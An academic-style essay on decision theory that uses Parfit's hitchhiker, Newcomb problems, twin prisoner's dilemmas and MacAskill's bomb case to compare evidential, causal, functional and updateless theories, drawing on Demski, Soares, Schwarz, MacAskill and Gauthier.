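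The other axis is updating. On their definition, an updateless agent not only leaves out the observation but also evaluates rules instead of acts. With RULE for the decision rule and the rest of the notation as before, the agent chooses the act *a* or the rule *d* that maximises:

- EDT: E(*V* | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*) in a causal model
- Updateful FDT: E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*) in a logical-causal model
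- Updateless EDT: E(*V* | RULE = *d*)
- Updateless CDT: E(*V* | do(RULE = *d*)) in a causal model
- FDT: E(*V* | do(RULE = *d*)) in a logical-causal model

This simplifies a scheme that Scott Garrabrant described in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Garrabrant's scheme had eight positions because it included a third axis, for whether the agent thinks of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object. MacDermott and colleagues merge this axis with the evidential–causal one because it seems to make no difference to an evidential agent, who treats what she does here as evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere.

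The six theories are tested on both versions of Newcomb's problem and on a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Changing how the code compiles on one agent's machine changes her twin's behaviour in a logical-causal model, but not in a causal model.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
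| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Pay |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

The hitchhiker column is an addition that follows from the transparent Newcomb column, because the two problems have the same structure and the same differences in payoff. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) also treats the two problems as equivalent and agrees that followers of EDT and CDT take both transparent boxes, while followers of the updateless versions of those theories take one.

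### Refusing with the dependence in view

In the hitchhiker column, the verdict depends only on whether the agent updates. Updateful FDT shows this best. Its followers take one box in the original Newcomb problem and cooperate with their twins, so they clearly take account of logical dependence.

When such a hitchhiker imagines refusing to pay, she infers from her model that the driver would probably have foreseen it. But under the formula she also conditions on being in the city, so she treats the rescue as fixed, compares −1,000 for paying with 0 for refusing, and refuses.

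In the desert she would accept Carlsmith's bomb, as followers of CDT and EDT would. MacDermott and colleagues use the appeal of such commitments to motivate updateless theories. Under these theories, an agent simply acts as she would have wanted to commit herself to act.

### Paying without logical dependence

A follower of updateless CDT recognises only physical causes, but her disposition to pay or refuse is a physical cause of the driver's judgement. So when she sets her rule to "pay" or "refuse", she gets the same totals as a follower of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues make the corresponding point about the transparent Newcomb problem, where the causal and logical-causal models are the same.

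The hitchhiker can therefore decide to pay the driver without solving the open problem of how to reason about a function returning something it does not return. An experiment could, in principle, provide all the information the hitchhiker needs. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could learn a model for updateless CDT by assigning decision rules to agents at random. An experimenter could train some travellers to pay and others to refuse, send them all into the desert, and count how many from each group come back. By contrast, nobody knows of an experiment, even in principle, that would show the effects of changing a function everywhere at once.

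A defender of ordinary CDT might object that updateless CDT is not really causal, since the hitchhiker can no longer change her past disposition. But this objection is about which causes she should count, and it does not show that she needs non-causal dependence to pay.

The logical ingredient would matter with a different driver. Suppose the hitchhiker is a computer program and the driver has never examined her but owns another copy of the program. He asks the copy what it would do in the city, and gives her the ride if the copy would pay. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, changing the rule on her machine has no physical effect on the copy. A follower of updateless CDT therefore assigns the ride the same probability *r* whichever rule she considers, finds paying worse by 1,000*r*, and refuses. A follower of FDT pays, because in her model changing the rule on one machine also changes it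 on the other.

Updateless EDT also recommends paying here, since the traveller's own rule is evidence about her copy's. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined. But it can go wrong with a driver who uses footwear to predict whether travellers will pay, and who is right about 70% of payers and 70% of refusers. If the traveller's starting probabilities leave out what she knows about her own shoes, being a payer is good evidence that she is wearing boots. Paying then looks worth −300,700 and refusing −700,000, so she pays, although becoming a payer would not change her shoes. If she includes that knowledge, the correlation disappears and she refuses.

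Sjölander (2026) compares his variable for an agent's decision theory to the rule node of MacDermott and colleagues. He also treats the link between the agent and the prediction as ordinary causation. He asks which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population in the original Newcomb problem, and finds that the answer depends on how strongly the theory affects the prediction. With the usual sums in the boxes, EDT earns more than CDT if imposing EDT lowers the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

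He criticizes the 2023 framework for not formally separating what an agent expects from what is objectively true. If the hitchhiker follows an updateless theory but wrongly believes that this driver judges by footwear, she decides to refuse to pay. The driver, who actually reads faces, then leaves her in the desert, where she may die. The verdicts in the table therefore hold only for agents who understand how the driver judges them.

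### Choosing a policy while updating

Since all three updateless theories evaluate rules, one might think that evaluating rules is what makes their followers pay. The totals for the two policies show otherwise:

| Policy | Contribution of cases in the city | Contribution of cases in the desert | Value without updating | Value given that she is in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × (−1,000) = −990 | 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000 | −10,990 | −990 / 0.99 = −1,000 |
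| Refuse | 0.01 × 0 = 0 | 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000 | −990,000 | 0 / 0.01 = 0 |

A hitchhiker who chooses between policies but conditions on being in the city compares −1,000 for paying with 0 for refusing, so she refuses. The only reason to be someone who pays is that those who don't are left to die in the desert, and conditioning on the rescue excludes those deaths from her calculation. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observation would act differently if she evaluated policies instead of acts. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

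In the 2021 exchange, Carlsmith asked for a case in which an agent who evaluates policies but still updates would act differently from one who does not update. Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered with counterfactual mugging. According to the formulas above, Parfit's hitchhiker is another such case.

An agent who ignores the rescue but still evaluates her act also refuses to pay. In a causal model, her act does not affect whether she gets the ride, so paying is again worse by 1,000*r*. An evidential agent learns that the driver took her when she supposes that she pays or that she keeps the money, because she can do either only at the cash machine. She is then back to comparing −1,000 with 0. Under either theory, she pays only if she makes both changes.

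The agent has to ignore only the rescue and anything she could infer it from, such as the sight of the cash machine. She can update on the price of the ride, the driver's record and the fact that he stopped, because none of these depends on what she would do in the city. The policy of paying is still worth −10,990 and the policy of refusing −990,000.

Dividing theories into updateful and updateless obscures these intermediate possibilities. In the exchange, Demski said a basic problem for UDT is that it does not settle which prior probabilities an agent should use, or how much information they should include. His later essay *Coherent Care* counts this as a real disadvantage, since an agent who follows CDT or EDT needs only her current probabilities.

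*Coherent Care* also rejects the idea that updateful and updateless theories simply answer different questions, one about the best act and the other about the best policy. Demski argues that a decision problem should let us insert a decision procedure and see how it performs, which requires more than a description of the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. On his definition, a hitchhiker's problem that began at the cash machine would be incomplete, because it would leave out how different procedures fare in the desert.

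### Whether timeless decision theory is updateful FDT

TDT has the agent intervene on the output of her computation and update on what she sees, which sounds like the definition of updateful FDT. In the 2021 exchange, Demski said that "Updateful FDT is basically TDT." Rob Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had meant the name FDT to cover only approaches like UDT. MacDermott and colleagues cite the exchange but do not equate the two theories. They write that, to their knowledge, no updateful version of FDT had previously appeared in the literature.

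If TDT were the same as FDT with updating on the rescue, it would tell the hitchhiker to refuse to pay. Yet the LessWrong wiki's entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, which Demski last edited in February 2025, lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. It also states that the agent updates on her observations before calculating expected value. Both statements can be true only if she can update on the rescue and still treat whether it happened as depending on her output.

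The forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* leaves the same matter open. It describes TDT as doing what one would have committed to in advance, given everything one has observed so far. A rescued hitchhiker who imagines making that commitment in the desert could assume that the driver will take her whatever she commits to, and so commit to refusing to pay. She could also conclude that he reads her correctly and will leave her if she commits to refusing, and so commit to paying.

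Updateful FDT is the same as TDT only if TDT holds the rescue fixed, and that version of TDT does not match what Yudkowsky reported about his theory in 2009.

In the version that does fit, the agent learns from the rescue and then recomputes it, and none of the six formulas describes her. MacDermott and colleagues follow Judea Pearl in distinguishing models of associations, models of the effects of interventions, and models of counterfactuals. The two evidential formulas need only a model of associations, and the other four need a model of interventions. An agent who recomputes the rescue needs a counterfactual model, because she wants to know what this driver, who did take her, would have done if her output had been different.

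MacDermott and colleagues seem to rely on this kind of reasoning themselves when they remark that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about a problem called XOR blackmail. As Casper describes it, an all-knowing blackmailer tells the agent that either she will send him $100 or she has a lesion that will harm her later, but not both. Suppose he would say this only if it were true. A follower of EDT sends the money, because sending it would prove that she has no lesion. A follower of updateful FDT would presumably keep it, because her output does not affect the lesion.

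But under the printed formula for updateful FDT, she sends it. If she imagines the output "send" and discards every case in which the blackmailer's message would have been false, she is healthy in all the remaining cases. If she imagines the output "keep", she has the lesion in every remaining case. To get the intuitive answer, she has to learn what she can from the message first, and then change her output without changing whether she has the lesion. A hitchhiker who reasons in that order about her rescue will usually pay the driver.

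## Whether paying is rational once the rescue is certain

A critic of functional decision theory can accept every calculation so far and agree that travellers who will pay usually live, while those who won't usually die. She can still think that a traveller who has reached the city should keep the money.

### The case for keeping the money

The hitchhiker is in the city, and the driver cannot take her back to the desert. She will live whether or not she pays, and paying would leave her $1,000 poorer. The problem rules out guilt, effects on her reputation and any future dealings with the driver. A friend at the cash machine who knew all this and cared only about her would tell her to walk away.

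MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns this reasoning into a general principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her most. She needs no theory of expected value, because she has no uncertainty to average over. The rescued hitchhiker meets these conditions, so under the principle she should refuse to pay. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that one could write a very similar principle for near-certainty.

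Soares denies that a hitchhiker who pays is giving up a guaranteed payoff. If the driver is always right, nobody who would refuse to pay ever reaches the city, so "safe and $1,000 richer" was never one of her options. He grants that critics may fairly call it crazy to imagine being in the desert while looking at a cash machine. But the dispute is then about what situation she should imagine herself in if she refused, and a critic who simply compares −1,000 with 0 has assumed that she would still be safe in the city.

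Soares divides the problem with a fallible driver into two cases. If the driver reads the hitchhiker correctly, refusing means death, and if he misreads her, refusing is better than paying. Soares thinks she doesn't control the driver's accuracy, so it would be a mistake for her to argue that, since she is already in the city, refusing would put her in the second case.

Causal decision theorists also appeal to dominance. Whatever the driver predicted, refusing never leaves the hitchhiker worse off, and it leaves her $1,000 better off if he took her. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this comparison because it holds the prediction fixed while her act changes. If everything that depends on her decision function changes with it, paying is better. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between them.

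Schwarz thinks the critics' reading is the more natural one in ordinary English. If someone looking at an empty box asks what would happen if she took it, we would naturally say that she would get an empty box. Likewise, if the hitchhiker walked away now without paying, she would be in the city with her money. He allows that a "backtracking" reading, which reasons from an act to what must have happened earlier, can become possible when a predictor is very reliable. But he advised Yudkowsky and Soares to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to discuss only what would happen if their theory recommended something different.

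Both sides can accept that the hitchhiker would gain $1,000 by walking away without paying, and that she would probably have died if her way of deciding had led her to refuse. They disagree about which of these facts she should base her decision on.

Soares also limits what the hitchhiker can claim to control. If two exact copies of a person exist at different times, their shared choice affects what happens after the earlier copy acts, but only in ways the later copy has not yet observed. Otherwise the two would have different memories and would not be exact copies. The hitchhiker at the cash machine remembers the ride, so she, with all her memories, does not control whether it happened. Soares would say that the hitchhiker's decision algorithm, a much smaller part of her that was already at work in the desert, did control it. A critic can ask why she should pay for something she no longer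 controls. Soares answers that the hitchhiker cannot set her algorithm aside and choose something other than what it returns.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit's book has a section titled "Could It Be Rational to Cause Oneself to Act Irrationally?", and his answer is yes. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. He likewise thinks it would be rational for the stranded motorist to make himself trustworthy, but not rational for him to pay.

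The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he argued that an act can be rational because it belongs to a plan that was worth adopting. When the time comes to act, however, the agent must still expect to do better by carrying out the plan than she would have expected to do if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay meets this condition, because she ends up with −1,000 by carrying it out and could have expected −990,000 without it. A threat to hurt both herself and an opponent fails the condition once the opponent has ignored it. Carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so she should not do so.

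Under the theory that Greene (2013) calls "inceptive maximization" in *Rationality and Success*, an agent evaluates plans only at the start and carries out the one that had the highest expected value then. Greene treats the hitchhiker's problem and similar cases as Newcomb problems in which someone has already opened the million-dollar box. He thinks philosophers reject paying because they take it as an axiom that a rational agent does what is best from now on. He would instead judge a rule of rationality by whether it reliably gets agents what they value, given their beliefs. He predicts that, given enough time and variety of circumstances, people will adopt rules that pass this test, because other rules keep hurting those who follow them.

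Parfit could accept that prediction, since it is about which dispositions spread, and he already agreed that trustworthiness is worth having. His example of the drug shows that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts. But the drug works by destroying the man's ability to reason, whereas the hitchhiker can pay while reasoning normally and can explain why she does. The example therefore shows only that the usefulness of her disposition isn't enough by itself to make paying rational, not that paying is irrational.

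### Three arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the thousand dollars behind in the transparent Newcomb problem when the agent sees that the other box is full. These are also arguments for paying the driver, because the transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are equivalent.

The first is about precommitment. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to pay if they had the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one were bound. A traveller who does so avoids the cost of a binding device and is rescued even if she doesn't have one.

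The best objection is that making a commitment and keeping one have different effects. The commitment causes the rescue, while paying afterward causes only the loss of $1,000, so an agent can consistently want to make the commitment and not want to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent's plans can conflict over time in this way. They reply that a correct theory should endorse its own use, while CDT advises its followers to stop using it in future problems of this kind, though not in those already under way. This is a defect in CDT as a guide for someone still in the desert. It would count against refusing to pay in the city only if a theory that was bad to follow in the desert must also give bad advice at the cash machine, and Parfit denied that.

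The second argument is about the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. But a follower of EDT facing two transparent boxes would pay to wear a blindfold. She takes only box B if she can't see inside it and both boxes if she can, so by her own calculation the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 (990,000 − 11,000), provided that the predictor takes the blindfold into account.

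This argument works much better against EDT than against CDT. A follower of CDT takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she has no reason to buy one. A defender of EDT can also question the general principle. Information is harmless if nobody else reacts to the fact that one will have it, but the predictor and the driver do react. The hitchhiker is hurt because the driver foresees what she will do when she knows she is safe. In games against other people, being known to be ignorant is often an advantage.

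The third argument is about results, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the other two depend on it. Followers of FDT nearly always see a full box, and followers of CDT and EDT nearly always see an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents", meaning people who would take both boxes. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide books on the correct theory of rationality from one's family.

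Schwarz replies that whether payers do better depends on whom one counts. Payers do better among everyone who meets the driver, but among people who are already in the city, refusers do better by $1,000 each. He prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems without asking how the agents came to face them, and by that test CDT usually does better. He admits that he cannot prove that his test is the right one.

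MacAskill similarly argues that the theory he would want the daughter to follow depends on what the world is like and what he knows about it. If he already knew what was in the boxes and she did not, he would hope that she followed CDT. Likewise, a father who knows that his daughter is stranded in the desert should hope that she is someone who pays, but once she has telephoned from the city, he can hope that she keeps the money.

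Yudkowsky and Soares try to rule out some of these comparisons by restricting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. A problem that rewards people for following a particular theory is unfair. In their example, a rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet would do very well if a predictor rewarded exactly those who followed it. The driver isn't like this predictor, since he cares only whether the hitchhiker will pay. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and they describe how a problem can single out one agent even when the outcome depends only on acts. If someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of Fiona does, Fiona always loses and others may not. MacAskill objects that a theory gets little support from the claim that it does best in a class of problems nobody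 can define.

In the discussion below MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski offers a clearer standard from updateless decision theory. By that standard, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value under the probabilities that describe the whole problem. In game theory terms, paying is part of the best strategy for the game that starts in the desert, but not for the part that starts at the cash machine. Demski drops the usual requirement that a strategy also be best from every later point.

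MacAskill had anticipated something like this and thought it absurd. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and learned that she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that she should order avocado, judged by her old probabilities. Demski answers that she can have a policy of ordering whichever she turns out to like, which is better than always ordering avocado even by her old probabilities. Demski is right, since an agent who doesn't update can still respond differently to different observations. But his standard counts the deaths in the desert from the start, so it cannot persuade a critic who thinks they no longer matter.

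### Paying out of honour

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to framing the choice to pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. On their view the two problems are equivalent, so a purely selfish agent should treat them the same way if the payoffs are complete. Someone who wants to keep both answers has to find something in the hitchhiker's case that the payoffs leave out.

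In his review, Schwarz suggests designing a successful agent by changing what she cares about and having her still follow CDT, rather than giving her a new decision theory. His examples are blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma. If she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, she will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers will leave her alone. If she cares about her twin as much as about herself, she will cooperate with her twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, a hitchhiker who would hate cheating her rescuer more than losing $1,000 will pay under CDT, and the driver can see that she will.

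This plausibly explains why paying seems so obviously right, since most people do care about such things, but it does not answer the question about the selfish hitchhiker. It also requires stronger feelings as the price rises. To be rescued for $900,000, a follower of CDT would have to mind cheating the driver almost as much as dying. A commenter on Schwarz's review adds that this method blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategies for achieving them.

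### The bomb

If the hitchhiker should pay because payers do better overall, the same reasoning should hold when following it means losing much more than $1,000. MacAskill devised a case to test this. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if it predicted she would take Right. It erred only once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor is long dead, but it wrote a note saying that it had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

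According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take Left and burn, because if her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100 and live. MacAskill considers FDT's advice here worse than any implausible advice that CDT or EDT gives.

A commenter on the essay noticed that his description of the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it whatever the real agent would do on seeing a bomb. The real agent can then take Right without affecting the prediction, and updateless decision theory also recommends that she do so. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) avoids this problem by having the predictor ask what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

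With that correction, the advice to take Left follows. Let *e* be the predictor's error rate, and suppose the agent values her life at $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's case. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb dies with probability *e* and otherwise loses nothing. An agent who would take Right loses $100 with probability 1 − *e* and otherwise finds no bomb and takes Left for free. Taking Left is the better policy whenever *e* is below about one in 10,000. If the error rate is one in a trillion trillion, the expected cost of that policy is 10⁻¹⁸ dollars.

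One commenter replies that an agent who sees the bomb should suspect that someone has misinformed her about the predictor. That is sensible, but an updateless agent takes Right only if, before looking, she already put the predictor's overall error rate above about one in 10,000.

The problem also arises outside updateless theories, for the version of TDT that usually pays in the hitchhiker's case. A follower of this version learns from the bomb and then recomputes whether it would be there. She also takes Left, unless she had given herself a probability of less than about 10⁻²⁰ of taking Right.

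The two cases compare as follows:

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | She is in the city | There is a bomb in Left |
| What the prediction must have been | She will pay | She will take Right |
| What FDT recommends | Pay | Take Left |
| The prediction, if she follows FDT | Correct | Wrong |
| What following FDT costs her now | $1,000 | Her life |
| How often a follower of FDT sees this | 99 times in 100 | Once in a trillion trillion |

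In both cases the agent knows what the predictor did, the act that FDT recommends can only make her worse off from then on, and she would have wanted to commit herself to that act before the prediction. Anyone who defends payment only on the ground that she should do what she would have committed herself to do has to accept that she should choose death in the second case.

But the hitchhiker who pays is in the situation her policy normally leads to. The driver judged her correctly, and she is paying the expected price for her rescue. The agent who takes Left is in a situation her policy almost always prevents. If she sees the bomb and is sure she will take Left, she can infer that the predictor made a mistake, and she dies because of it.

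Demski compares the agent in front of the boxes to a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison explains why he does not find the advice bizarre. But the gambler has already lost, while the agent can still take Right. A gambler who could cancel her bet after seeing the dice would certainly do so. Demski can reply that nobody would offer such good odds to a gambler known to cancel losing bets. This is a reason to be a gambler who does not cancel them, and the critics already accept that there can be reasons to be a certain kind of agent.

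Schwarz makes the same objection with a milder case. Someone can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who almost never targets people who would refuse. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. A commenter pointed out that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when the blackmailer targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and that his objection then stands.

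Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the hitchhiker should pay, but the agent in the bomb case should not take Left. The hitchhiker who pays is better off than if she had never planned to pay. The agent who burns is worse off than if she had never planned to take Left, since she would then have lost only $100, so she should abandon her plan and take Right. By the same test, an agent should pay the blackmailer once the threat has arrived and refuse Omega once the coin has come up heads.

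This position has drawbacks. A predictor who knows that she will abandon her plan on seeing the bomb will put it there, so she loses $100 nearly every time, and blackmailers will target her. Before any of these predictions, she would want to commit herself to a stricter policy than the one she follows. But she never burns to death to save $100, and for a human being that seems a reasonable trade-off. Her position also means that the case for paying the driver does not have to depend on the advice to take Left.

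### How much of functional decision theory the hitchhiker needs

Other objections concern subjunctive dependence, the relation between an agent's decision function and a prediction of it. MacAskill doubts that this relation is well defined.

MacAskill asks us to imagine a physical process that affects both how people choose and whether the opaque box is full. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If someone instead looks at the process and fills the box according to what it shows about the agent, FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that the advice should change because the influence now passes through another agent's mind. He can also imagine many cases in between, with no obvious place for the advice to change.

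MacAskill also describes two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, prints a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. They run the same algorithm if the sign means the opposite in that country, and different algorithms if it means what it means here. MacAskill concludes that physical facts alone don't settle whether two systems run the same algorithm, and so don't settle what FDT recommends. Demski agrees that this is a serious challenge, but thinks we need facts about which algorithm a system runs anyway, for example to determine which physical systems can suffer.

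The hitchhiker case largely avoids both objections, because her disposition is an ordinary physical cause of what the driver sees in her face. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine reads her blush, and nobody has to decide whether two systems run the same algorithm. This causal link is enough for updateless CDT to recommend paying. The case also doesn't need a sharp boundary between predictors and mere correlations. If the driver relies less on her face and more on her shoes, the advantage of being a payer shrinks gradually, and the advice changes when paying and refusing are equally good policies.

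The same distinction helps with Schwarz's Procreation case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children, and that its followers live much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

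One commenter replied that the father cannot have faced quite the same choice, because his own existence was not at stake in the same way. Schwarz answered that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Whoever is right, the hitchhiker's disposition affected the driver's decision, whereas the son's disposition did not cause his father's. The hitchhiker can therefore pay without accepting that the son should have children.

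### One question or two

MacAskill proposes reconciling the two sides by evaluating acts separately from characters, dispositions and sets of rules. He compares this with chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. He would apply CDT to everything, and he mentions Parfit's hitchhiker as a case where this works: refusing to pay is the right act, even though the right kind of person to be is someone who pays. On his view, Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly been asking which decision procedure is best to have, while CDT and EDT were always theories about acts.

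MacAskill's view is a more general form of Parfit's verdict, and it is consistent because it judges the act and the disposition separately. But the hitchhiker cannot follow both parts of the advice. If she becomes someone who pays, she will pay, which MacAskill calls irrational, while if she always does what he calls rational, she will die in the desert. Demski points out in his reply that CDT and EDT, by their own standards, would often recommend adopting FDT for future problems, whereas FDT would recommend continuing to use FDT.

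His essay *Coherent Care* goes further and rejects the truce, partly because he thinks a decision problem must include how the agent came to be in it. He also argues that an agent's decisions at different times normally serve a common purpose, as an animal's organs do, and that good advice should not set them against one another. CDT and EDT set the hitchhiker's decisions against one another, because she would pay for a binding device in the desert and then escape from it in the city if she could.

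But Demski suggests that whether an agent should ignore what she has observed may depend on what she cares about. One agent might care about how things go across all the possibilities she once faced, and another only about the world she turns out to be in. He thinks the second agent may reasonably refuse to pay Omega, because she wants money in the real world and not in one where the coin fell differently. He has not worked out the details.

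On this suggestion, each side is partly right about the hitchhiker. If, once in the city, she cares only about herself as she stands at the cash machine, she has no reason to pay, and no argument about policies will give her one. But the driver can see in the desert that her concerns will narrow in this way, and so is unlikely to take her to the city. If she still cares in the city about what she cared about in the desert, including every way the ride might have gone, she has a reason to pay even though she knows she is safe.
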